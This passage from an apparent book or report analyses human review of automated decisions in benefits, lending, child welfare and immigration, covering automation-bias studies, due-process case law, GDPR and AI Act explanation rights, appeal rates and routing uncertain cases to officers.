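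The formula counts all errors equally, but some may be worse than others. In the example, the officers spared 150 people a wrongful cut and let 190 others keep money they shouldn't have had. If a wrongful cut is more than about 1.3 times as bad as an overpayment, the review did more good than harm, leaving aside the officers' wages. I expect most claimants, and many taxpayers, would think it is at least that bad.

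The officers in the example changed 340 of 10,000 outputs, an override rate of 3.4%. More than half of their changes were mistakes, but the agency could not tell that from the override rate alone. To estimate *c* and *f*, it has to know which outputs were wrong, for instance by having a second team investigate a random sample from scratch.

Some decisions, such as whether an applicant deserves a college place, have no agreed right answer to compare with. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, therefore tests whether different scores lead to different decisions about the same applicant. If the scores differ for arbitrary reasons and admissions staff follow them anyway, human review has not protected the applicant from that arbitrariness.

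### Following the system too much, too little or selectively

Automation bias lowers *c*. A reviewer may do nothing because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its advice despite evidence against it. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, raises *f*. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, people may discount its forecasts even though it still outperforms them.

Automation bias can arise even with a simple model. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) analyses what could go wrong with Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits. A caseworker who sees Avola as simply implementing the law may assume that it can't be biased and stop looking for errors. The analysis identifies this as a hazard but doesn't measure how often it happens.

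In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked about 550 online workers to predict whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the score alone. They couldn't judge how accurate the score was. They also responded to it differently depending on the defendant's race, which raised their predictions for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

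A risk score can change people's priorities as well as their predictions. In a 2021 experiment by Green and Chen with 2,140 members of the public, participants who saw a score in simulated bail decisions became more sensitive to risk, and the racial disparity in detention grew by 1.9%. In simulated decisions about government loans, they became more cautious and gave 8.3% less aid. The score only estimated risk, and people were supposed to decide how much risk the government should accept.

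Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with rather different results:

- **605 participants.** They were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert.
- **904 participants.** Again they showed no special deference to the algorithm. But they followed advice more readily if it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.
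- **1,345 civil servants.** They showed neither tendency. The experiment took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more alert to discrimination.

The lack of special deference to algorithms is only partly reassuring, because people can also defer too much to human experts. The explanation for the civil servants' results is plausible, but testing it would require repeating the experiment years after the scandal.

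Selective adherence could create discrimination even with an unbiased system. Suppose a detector wrongly proposes reducing payments to 500 people in each of two groups. If officers catch 40% of the errors in one group and 15% in the other, 300 people in the first group and 425 in the second lose money they are owed, and an audit of the detector alone would not reveal the difference.

There is also some evidence from real officials. According to Green, police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, have frequently overridden a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant. Whether they were wrong to do so depends partly on how cautious a judge should be. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, which is harder to defend.

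### People and AI combined

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by a small margin of 0.23 standard deviations. It did worse in decision tasks but tended to do better in tasks that involved creating something.

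When people were better than the AI, the two together did better than either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern, which the average hides, as counter-intuitive. In one experiment, people identified 81% of bird pictures correctly and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, the AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%, but together they reached 69%.

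This pattern is less surprising given that a reviewer has to recognize when the software is wrong. Someone who knows birds can often see that it has confused two species, but a person who is right about fake reviews 55% of the time, barely better than chance, has little basis for overruling software that is right 73% of the time. When operators adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, their reviewers are likely to be in that same position.

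The same meta-analysis found that combinations of people and systems did considerably better than people alone. So giving an official a good score may well help if she would make the decision anyway, but adding a less accurate official may make the results worse if the system would otherwise decide. Both findings are averages, and many of the experiments used tasks quite unlike a decision about someone's benefits.

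### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer work partly confirms the older results. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. These workers had an incentive to finish quickly and no stake in the decisions. When experts did tasks that resembled their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. Green and Chen's participants were also online workers, so trained officials may do better than they did.

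Wrong advice can mislead experts too. In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% overall, while the others scored 85%. Since only half of their cases had errors, the drop in those cases was presumably about twice as large. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

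Language models' output may be especially hard to review because it is so well written. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. They also report that experienced programmers who supervise coding agents tend to treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. A benefits officer could similarly trust a draft explaining a reduction in benefits because it is clear and polite. A bare score of 0.87 has less potential to mislead her in this way.

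Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops where experts in psychology and computer science checked a language model's grading of student tests. Each expert had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The workshops explored how the experts experienced the work and what they wanted from the software, so they provide no error rate. The findings suggest that reviewers should not be told to check everything if they don't have time to do so.

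There is still little research on reviewers in their ordinary jobs. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of programmers who use software agents, notes that most work on oversight is conceptual or relies on controlled experiments with mostly artificial checking tasks. We therefore know more about how people use an unfamiliar score in a short experiment than about how officers use one they have worked with for years.

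### The screeners in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. A tool gives them a score that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores, which created a natural experiment.

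De-Arteaga and colleagues, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The staff were handling real children's cases and didn't know they were taking part in a test, which makes the result more relevant to public administration than most laboratory findings.

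A later study of the same hotline suggests that staff can also correct bias. Cheng and colleagues found in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) that the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20% between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. With the staff's decisions, the gap was 9%. (A smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the individual decisions were more accurate.)

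Unlike many reviewers, the hotline staff knew what the caller had said, which the score did not take into account, and could look up the family's records. A miscalculated score might therefore conflict with that information. A score that was wrong because the records were wrong would have been much harder to spot.

### What helps a reviewer

Independent information is probably the most useful thing an operator can give a reviewer. If an officer only rereads the wage data that the detector used, she has no new evidence that would reveal an employer's mistake. If she telephones the employer, she might catch 80% of the wrongful reductions and cancel only 0.5% of the correct ones. If the system is wrong 5% of the time, this would reduce the error rate to about 1.5%. At half an hour per call, 10,000 calls would take 5,000 hours, or about three full-time staff for a year.

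De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people relied more on automated advice when they were under time pressure or the task was complex, and less when they had to account for their decisions to others. An officer can be accountable for how carefully she checked a file without taking the blame for the detector's errors, so the finding about accountability need not conflict with the worry about moral crumple zones.

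The number of files affects a reviewer's attention as well as the time she has for each one. She can consider each case individually if she sees 20 proposed reductions a week, but after 250 correct files in a row she may stop expecting an error. She also needs to find out how her decisions turned out. If she wrongly approves a reduction, she may never hear about it, because a claimant who was not overpaid but doesn't appeal looks the same to her as one who was. If the agency investigates a sample of files afterwards and tells her the results, she has a chance to learn which of the detector's outputs to distrust.

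Asking people to make a preliminary decision before they see the system's suggestion can improve the result, according to experiments that Green cites, but the officer then has to do all the work the system was meant to save. Explaining the output is a more popular remedy. In the research he reviews, however, explanations often failed to help people use predictions well, and sometimes increased trust in wrong ones. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it.

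Reviewers' effectiveness also depends on the organisation. Faas and colleagues draw on a theory by Sterz and co-authors that effective reviewers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when they should, control over their own behaviour (which they may lack if exhausted, for example) and the motivation to do the job properly. Managers influence all four. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), an ethnographic study of child-welfare caseworkers, similarly found that algorithms can support professional judgement if the agency's procedures also fully support that judgement. Otherwise, relying too much on algorithms can damage it.

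### Whether oversight rules protect bad systems

Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight may do more harm than having reviewers who merely fail to help. He examined 41 laws, proposals and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. His argument against them goes like this:

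1. People have good reasons to object to some government algorithms, such as errors, bias and inflexibility.
2. Governments answer these objections by promising that a person will oversee the algorithm.
3. Most evidence suggests that people can't reliably correct its errors or biases.
4. So the promise makes a flawed system more acceptable without making it much safer, and moves the blame from those who chose it to those who operate it.

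One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. The court doubted the program's accuracy and fairness but relied on judges to use it with discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and in those cases all the court's doubts apply again.

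He finds the same double message outside the courts. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped decide what support jobseekers would get. When people criticised it, the service described it as just a "second opinion" for its staff to review.

Green concludes that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. This seems right for an inaccurate detector, but less so for a system that handles ordinary claims well and may still need someone to notice unusual ones. The Allegheny staff show that people can sometimes do this.

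Defenders of oversight can also question the third step. Much of the evidence comes from people with little expertise and no stake in the result, and Green wrote before the more recent studies of experts. He accepts that better design could improve oversight and considers it an open question by how much. But the 2024 meta-analysis and the finding that ChatGPT misled doctors both support his claim, so the newer research narrows it without refuting it.

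The fourth step is partly a claim about politics. Green's examples show that agencies use human oversight to defend their algorithms, but not that they would have dropped the algorithms without that defense. Some might have kept the algorithms and removed the reviewers, which would be worse for claimants wherever the system's error rate is high.

Another reply is that reviewers serve purposes other than accuracy. An officer who adds a few errors may still give claimants a hearing, reasons they can understand and someone to complain to. That is a fair defence of keeping officers, but agencies don't usually offer it. An agency that keeps officers for these reasons should give them time to talk to claimants. If it instead claims that officers protect claimants from the system's mistakes, it should be able to produce its figures for *c* and *f*.

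## Notice, explanation and appeal after the decision

Reviewers miss many errors, and a solely automated decision has no reviewer, so the person who receives a wrong decision has to get it corrected herself. She needs to find out that software made the decision, learn the reasons, make her case to someone who can change the result, get by in the meantime and recover what she lost. Many people never start this process, and those who do can fail at any step.

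### A hearing before the payments stop

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) involved 20 New York City residents who had lost their welfare payments or were about to. The city gave recipients seven days' notice and its reasons. A recipient could ask a senior official to review the file and could submit a written statement, but couldn't speak to the official. A full hearing was available only after the payments had stopped. Recipients who won received everything the city had withheld.

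The Court held that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped the payments. The US Constitution forbids states from taking someone's property without due process of law, and the Court treated welfare as an entitlement that this rule protects. At the hearing, the city had to let the recipient present her evidence in person and question the witnesses against her. The deciding official had to be impartial, could not have taken part in the original determination, and had to give reasons.

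The timing mattered because people on welfare have nothing to fall back on. Someone whose payments stop by mistake may have no money for food or rent while she waits, and trying to find both leaves her little time to challenge the decision. The Court quoted two scholars who wrote that an appeal takes "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have". New York's rules allowed 22 working days from the request for a hearing to the decision, but its side conceded in court that officials didn't meet this deadline.

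Justice Black dissented, arguing that the state would have to keep paying people it owed nothing, many of whom could never pay the money back. He predicted that officials would respond by investigating new applicants exhaustively, so people in need would have to wait longer before their benefits began.

Suppose 2,000 people contest a cut of €300 a month, half of them are right, and each dispute takes four months. If payments continue during the dispute, the agency pays €1.2 million to the 1,000 people who are not entitled to it. If payments stop, the 1,000 who are entitled go without the same €1.2 million until they win. An agency can wait for €1,200 much more easily than a tenant can. But if only 200 of the 2,000 were right, the agency would pay €2.16 million to people who were not entitled to it so that those 200 did not have to wait for a total of €240,000, and Black's objection would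 be harder to answer.

The Supreme Court limited the rule six years later. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because they don't depend on financial need and the cases turn mostly on medical records. Claimants at the time waited more than a year for the result of a hearing. The constitutional rule binds only the state, so a lender or a taxi platform owes nobody a hearing under it.

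A review after a decision takes effect is weaker than a review beforehand, even if the same official conducts it with the same care. An agency that must hold a hearing before stopping payments has to keep paying until then, so delay costs it money. Once the payments have stopped, only the claimant loses money by waiting. She also has to request the review herself, and if she doesn't, any mistake goes uncorrected.

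Danielle Citron, an American law professor, argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that software can make these protections meaningless even where the agency still holds hearings. A computer-generated notice may contain no real reasons, and a hearing officer may assume that the computer's decision is correct. Programmers can also change the law by accident when they translate it into code. In her best-known example, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system.

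Citron wanted every system to keep an audit trail, a record of the facts and rules behind each decision. Hearing officers would have to explain how far they had relied on the computer, and would be trained about automation bias. She also argued that when courts weigh cost under *Mathews*, they should count the benefit to everyone affected by a fault in the code. Having an expert examine the code is expensive for one claimant's hearing, but the same fault may affect thousands of people.

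### Finding out that software decided

The GDPR requires operators to tell people about solely automated decisions when collecting their data, and again if someone asks. Still, in a Dutch survey of 1,480 residents, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in such decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026).

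Notice matters most to people who never applied for anything. A loan applicant at least knows that the lender has her form, but a debtor may not know that a program has looked at her social media. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) describes an investigation of 29 debt collection agencies, which the Dutch data protection regulator published in October 2026. Agencies used algorithms to search for information about debtors, including their social media activity, and to calculate the chance of getting the money. Some decisions were fully automated, and the agencies often didn't know which rules applied. The regulator told them to explain to debtors how they use algorithms.

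The duty to give notice also depends on how the operator classifies its own decisions. If a lender counts a token human review as meaningful, it won't tell applicants that software refused them, so they have no reason to ask what the reviewer did.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform or other hosting service that removes a user's post or closes an account for breaking its rules must give reasons, whether a person or software made the decision, and must disclose any part automation played, according to Mondaq. The user therefore learns about the software even if a moderator approved the result.

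### The argument over a right to an explanation

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR entitles people to know why a system decided against them. The preamble mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision", but it isn't binding. Article 22(3), which lists the safeguards, doesn't include explanation. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", which could mean either the reasons for one decision or a general description of the system.

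In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Floridi, Mittelstadt and Wachter argued that the GDPR let an applicant learn how the scoring worked in general, but not why she had failed. Brkan and Bonnet, in *Legal and Technical Feasibility of the GDPR's Quest for Explanation*, argued that a right to explanation follows from several provisions read together. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) still describes the right as contested and treats the GDPR's articles mainly as rights to information.

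The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and sent her a score that showed very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal. When she asked for more, it said that the rest was a trade secret.

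The Court held that CK had a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result. Its main reason was that the GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for them. The operator must therefore explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, so that she can tell which data it used. This includes explaining why the real result differed from the flattering one she received.

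An expert appointed by the court in Vienna wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, the value of each factor and the scores given to other people around the same time. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step counts as an explanation, because most people can't use them. It also held that complexity doesn't excuse the operator from explaining. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

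A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by calling its method a trade secret. It must show the information it claims is secret to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that normally let trade secrets override the right of access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Letting a regulator or court decide is a sensible compromise, but CK depends on an official to notice if the company's account doesn't match its calculations. The process is also slow. An Austrian court had ruled in her favour in October 2019, more than five years before she learned what the company had to explain.

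The administrative court in Wiesbaden applied the ruling to OQ's SCHUFA score, which a lender had used when it refused her a €5,000 loan in 2018. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence, explain why they help predict whether someone will repay, and describe how changes in her data would have altered the score. It must also explain why 85.96% counted as a high risk, which is not obvious to a layperson, but it can keep its formula secret.

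### Two letters about one refused loan

The Dutch regulator published draft guidelines on explanation in April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), an operator must give everyone a general explanation, usually before the decision, and a specific one to anyone who asks. The specific explanation must cover the data that affected the decision, the weight of each factor, intermediate steps such as scores, and how the data led to the result. The operator normally has a month to answer.

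In one of the draft's examples of a bad explanation, the lender tells an applicant that she "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1" and that it has therefore refused her loan. In the better version, it tells her that the amount she asked for had the most influence on the decision. That is an improvement, but it still lacks some of what the draft requires of a specific explanation.

Recall the woman who scored 598 when the cut-off was 600. Here is an inadequate letter to her:

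> Our system uses income, credit history and other factors. Your score was 598. Your past payment behaviour may have affected the result. We cannot disclose our scoring method.

An adequate one might read:

> Our software refused your application for €12,000. No employee looked at it. You scored 598 and needed 600. The size of the loan counted most, then a phone bill of €45 that a credit agency recorded as unpaid in March, then your income of €2,100 a month. Without the unpaid bill, you would have scored 611. For a loan of €11,500, you would have scored 601. If any of these facts is wrong, or if you want an employee to reconsider, you can reply to this letter with any evidence you have.

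The first letter might go to every applicant with a low score. It also uses the word "may", which an Amsterdam court has found too unclear for an explanation. She learns about the phone bill from the second letter. If the phone company cancelled that bill, she can prove it and should get the loan.

The comparison with a smaller loan helps her get some money but gives her nothing to contest. If the letter had contained only that comparison, she might have borrowed €11,500 and never discovered the mistake. An operator that chooses which comparisons to reveal can leave out any that would expose a mistake, so the Wiesbaden court's requirement to rank all the factors gives better protection.

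Comparisons can be revealing when they cover the right factors. The Dutch draft describes a Finnish man who asked why software had rejected his loan application and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

### Models that nobody can explain

The lender can write the second letter easily if its software is a small decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking in Europe's GDPR* notes that one can then trace every step from her income to the refusal. For more complex models, engineers use techniques that estimate how much each factor contributed or look for changes that would reverse the result. The Dutch draft warns that these techniques may not explain enough by themselves.

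The draft is strictest about opaque models, such as large neural networks, because the regulator knows of no sufficient technique for explaining their decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that operators who use these models for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their duties. In effect, the duty to explain decisions restricts which software operators may use.

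A language model's explanation of its decision doesn't show how it reached that decision. If a model outputs 3 as the square root of 9 and adds that 3 times 3 is 9, the arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't describe how the model arrived at the answer. The same is true of a fluent paragraph about why an applicant is a poor risk.

Mondaq's lawyers consider this one of the strictest positions so far. They reply that the law doesn't generally demand a perfect explanation, and that an operator can always describe the data, its policies, the model version and how it tested the model. This is true, but the description could be identical for every applicant, so it wouldn't tell the woman about her phone bill.

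A better reply starts from the Court's suggestion about comparisons. A lender can run even an opaque model again without the unpaid bill and see whether the result changes. If the model then consistently approves her, she has learned something useful. But if it refuses her at an income of €2,100, approves her at €2,200 and refuses her again at €2,300, the lender could not honestly present that pattern as a reason. The regulator seems right about models that behave like this, but too strict if it means every large neural network. The guidance may still change. CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for the regulator's May workshop, announced the final version for later in 2026.

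Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that an operator bases on the output of most high-risk AI systems. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

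Unlike the GDPR's right, the AI Act's right to an explanation can apply when a human makes the decision. In version (a) of the benefits example, an officer who cuts a payment after a learned model flagged the claimant would have to explain what part the flag played. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, claimants may not be able to rely on it before December 2027.

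### Being heard by someone who can change the result

Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people need a right to challenge automated decisions as well as rules that govern systems in general. They distinguish rights to contest by whether they consist of precise rules or a broad standard, and by whether they regulate only the procedure or also determine who should win.

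The GDPR requires an operator to let a person contest the decision, but it doesn't specify how to investigate her complaint or what would make it succeed. American law on credit card bills, one of Kaminski and Urban's comparisons, is far more precise. A customer has 60 days to dispute a charge. The card company must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and resolve the matter within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. She needn't pay the disputed amount while the company investigates, and the statute defines what counts as a billing error.

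Precise rules suit billing because most billing errors are of a few familiar kinds. Such rules would be harder to write for a fraud score. But a broad standard lets the operator judge complaints against itself by criteria it has chosen, and an applicant can't easily show that it judged her complaint badly.

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to let users complain free of charge for at least six months after a decision. A platform may let software remove posts, but it may not decide complaints solely by automated means, even if a moderator made the original decision. Qualified staff must supervise the answers.

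The rule is a reasonable way to use scarce staff, since most removals go unchallenged. Its weakness is the word "solely", which leaves room for the same token human review as under the GDPR. A dissatisfied user can take the dispute to an independent body, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

How a person can present her case also matters. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court required oral hearings partly because many welfare recipients couldn't write effectively, and partly because a speaker can respond to what seems to trouble the official. A web form with a 500-character limit still requires people to write and doesn't let them respond to an official's concerns.

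### While she waits, and afterwards

The GDPR doesn't generally suspend a decision while someone contests it. They can ask the operator to restrict its use of data whose accuracy they dispute, but that doesn't restore a payment that has already stopped. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* describes the case of Omega Young, a cancer patient in Indiana who lost her benefits in an automated system because she missed an appointment while in hospital, and who won her appeal the day after she died.

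Suspending a decision helps most when the decision takes away something the person already has, such as a benefit or a work account. Suspending a loan refusal wouldn't give the applicant any money, so the nearest equivalent for her is a quick review, before the seller of the car she wants finds another buyer.

A successful appeal usually restores what the operator withheld, but doesn't make up for the harm of going without it. A claimant underpaid by €300 a month for four months gets €1,200, though she may also have paid late fees or lost her flat. If a GDPR violation caused that harm, she can claim compensation for it, whether or not it was financial. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a violation alone isn't enough and claimants must prove harm, but that the harm needn't reach any minimum level of seriousness.

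Many of these claims are too small to bring alone. A woman who should have got a €12,000 loan at 6% but had to borrow at 9% would pay roughly €360 more in the first year, which wouldn't cover many hours of a lawyer's time. Regulators' fines don't compensate her, because the money goes to the state. After the €825 million fine against Uber, the group that had helped the French drivers obtain their data began preparing a class action for compensation, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

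### How many mistakes appeals correct

Suppose a system makes 100,000 adverse decisions and 10,000 of them are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly affected appeal (500 people) and 80% of those win (400 people), the other 9,600 wrong decisions remain uncorrected.

In general, if *W* decisions are wrong, a share *a* of the people affected appeal, and a share *s* of those succeed, then

errors that stand = *W*(1 − *as*)

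| Share of wrongly affected people who appeal | Errors corrected | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 9,600 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 8,400 |
| 50% | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 100% | 8,000 | 2,000 |

Better reviewers would make little difference at the top of the table, because 9,500 errors would remain uncorrected even if every justified appeal succeeded. Correcting half of the errors at the present success rate would require 62.5% of the people wrongly affected to appeal.

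Real appeal rates are often low. KFF, an American health policy organisation, studied requests for advance approval of treatment in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that many older Americans choose. In 2023 insurers denied 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. In the insurance plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, people appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in the same year, and insurers reversed 44% of the denials they appealed. (Neither dataset separates automated decisions from human ones.)

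About 82% of appeals against Medicare Advantage denials succeeded, but those successes amount to only 9.6% of all denials, because nobody appealed the other 88%. If a successful appeal means that the denial was wrong, the overall error rate could be anywhere from about 10%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 98%, if every one was wrong.

The reversal rate depends heavily on who appeals, even when the system's error rate stays the same. In the example above, the error rate is 10%, and 500 wrongly affected people appealed, of whom 400 won. If 0.1% of the 90,000 people whose decisions were right also appeal and all lose, there are 590 appeals and the reversal rate is 68%. If 5% of them appeal and all lose, there are 5,000 appeals and the rate is 8%.

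A reversal on appeal doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake. A doctor may send a missing test result with the appeal, in which case the insurer may have been right to refuse based on the file it had.

Measuring the overall error rate requires examining decisions whether or not anyone appealed them. The inspector general of the US health department examined a random sample of 250 Medicare Advantage denials from one week in June 2019, and reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's figures come from a different year and use a different test, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gap between 13% and 82% is what one would expect if people mostly appeal when they have a good case. Unappealed decisions can also be wrong much more often than 13% of the time. Michigan's unemployment agency reversed about 70% of the fraud findings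 that nobody had appealed.

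## Ways to limit harm without a person in every decision

Since few people appeal and reviewers often miss errors, an operator needs other ways to limit the damage a faulty system can do. The operator can restrict what the system may decide alone, delay the effect of its decisions, or look for mistakes that nobody has complained about. These measures all require staff, but not for every case.

### Systems that can approve but not refuse

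Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada lets software approve routine applications, or parts of them, but never refuse one. Its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes the process for visitors who want to extend their stay. The tool picks out the routine applications and finds those applicants eligible. An officer then does the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding. Complex applications go to an officer for a full review. For some other types of application, the department automates every step of an approval.

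The tool can't deny anyone a visa by itself, because an officer still considers any good application it fails to recognise. It also makes the eligibility stage 87% faster for simple visa files, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), though this is the department's own figure and covers only that stage.

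Officers might treat the lack of an automatic approval as a bad sign. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada trains them not to, according to its briefing note for the minister, *AI AND AUTOMATION FOR IMMIGRATION DECISIONS* (2026). Das, Ahmed and colleagues report in *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) that the department also doesn't tell visa officers the tool's rules or show them its analysis. But an officer who has to assess a file's eligibility can work out that the tool didn't approve it.

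A tool that can approve applicants but not refuse them can still disadvantage one group, even if the officers who decide the remaining cases are fair. Suppose two groups each have 10,000 applicants, of whom 9,000 are eligible. The tool approves 8,000 of the eligible applicants in the first group but only 3,000 in the second. Officers review everyone else and wrongly refuse 5% of the eligible people they see from each group, which is 50 people in the first and 300 in the second.

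Such a gap can arise without anyone intending it. The Canadian visa tool favours some people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years. The rule is sensible, but it doesn't help someone an officer wrongly refused in 2019, or someone who couldn't afford to travel before. Some of the department's rules also come from machine learning on old files, so they may reproduce the preferences of the officers who decided those cases.

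Waiting times are the best evidence that one-sided automation can disadvantage people. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Processing Applications for Permanent Residence* (2023) examined a tool used on applications from people sponsored by a spouse or partner in Canada. Applications that passed the eligibility stage automatically took 7.7 months on average, and the others took 9.5. Almost all Haitian applicants went to manual processing, and they waited twice as long for a final decision. Applicants from India and South Korea passed automatically more often and had shorter waits than average. The auditors acknowledge that conditions in a country can make its citizens' applications more complex, but the department hadn't examined how much of the delay this explained.

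The department had planned to use the time it saved to speed up the manual cases. Instead, it finished the automatically approved applications first, to meet higher admission targets, and left many of the others waiting. When staff or places are limited, a quick approval for one person can mean a longer wait for another, so a tool that only approves can still harm the people it doesn't approve.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

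Another option is to let the system decide the cases it is likely to get right, whether the answer is yes or no, and give the rest to an officer. This requires a cut-off. Suppose a wrong decision does €1,000 of harm, a review costs €20, and the officer gets 5% of cases wrong. If the system's chance of error is *p*, leaving the case to the system costs €1,000*p* on average. Giving it to the officer costs €20 + 0.05 × €1,000 = €70. The case should therefore go to the officer if *p* is above 7%.

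In general, if a wrong decision costs *L*, a review costs *r* and the officer errs with probability *h*, she should get the case when

*p* > *h* + *r*/*L*

Suppose an agency has 10,000 cases. The system's chance of error is 2% in 8,000 of them and 20% in the other 2,000.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Harm from errors | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system, in every case | 560 | €560,000 | €0 | €560,000 |
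| Officers, in every case | 500 | €500,000 | €200,000 | €700,000 |
| Officers in the 2,000 uncertain cases, the system in the rest | 260 | €260,000 | €40,000 | €300,000 |

The cut-off falls as the harm from a wrong decision rises, but never below the officer's own error rate, because passing a case to someone more likely than the system to get it wrong doesn't help. Even if a wrong decision did €100,000 of harm, the cut-off would be 5.02%.

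The 5% must be the officer's error rate on the cases she receives, which are the hard ones. If she gets 15% of those wrong, the cut-off rises to 17%. She will probably do best where she can get information the system doesn't have, for instance by asking for a payslip. She can add less when the question is whether someone will repay a loan, because she can't know that in advance either.

The cost of a review should include the burden on the person reviewed. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects benefit claims for staff to check, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of the department's reviews find a payment error, which would mean that about four in five reviewed claimants had been paid correctly. In the example, if a review also cost each claimant the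 equivalent of €50 in time and worry, the cut-off would rise from 7% to 12%.

### When the system's confidence is wrong

The rule works only if the system's estimates of its own errors are reliable. Engineers call a system calibrated if, for example, it is wrong in 4% of the cases where it estimates a 4% chance of error. A system can be calibrated for the whole population but not for a particular group.

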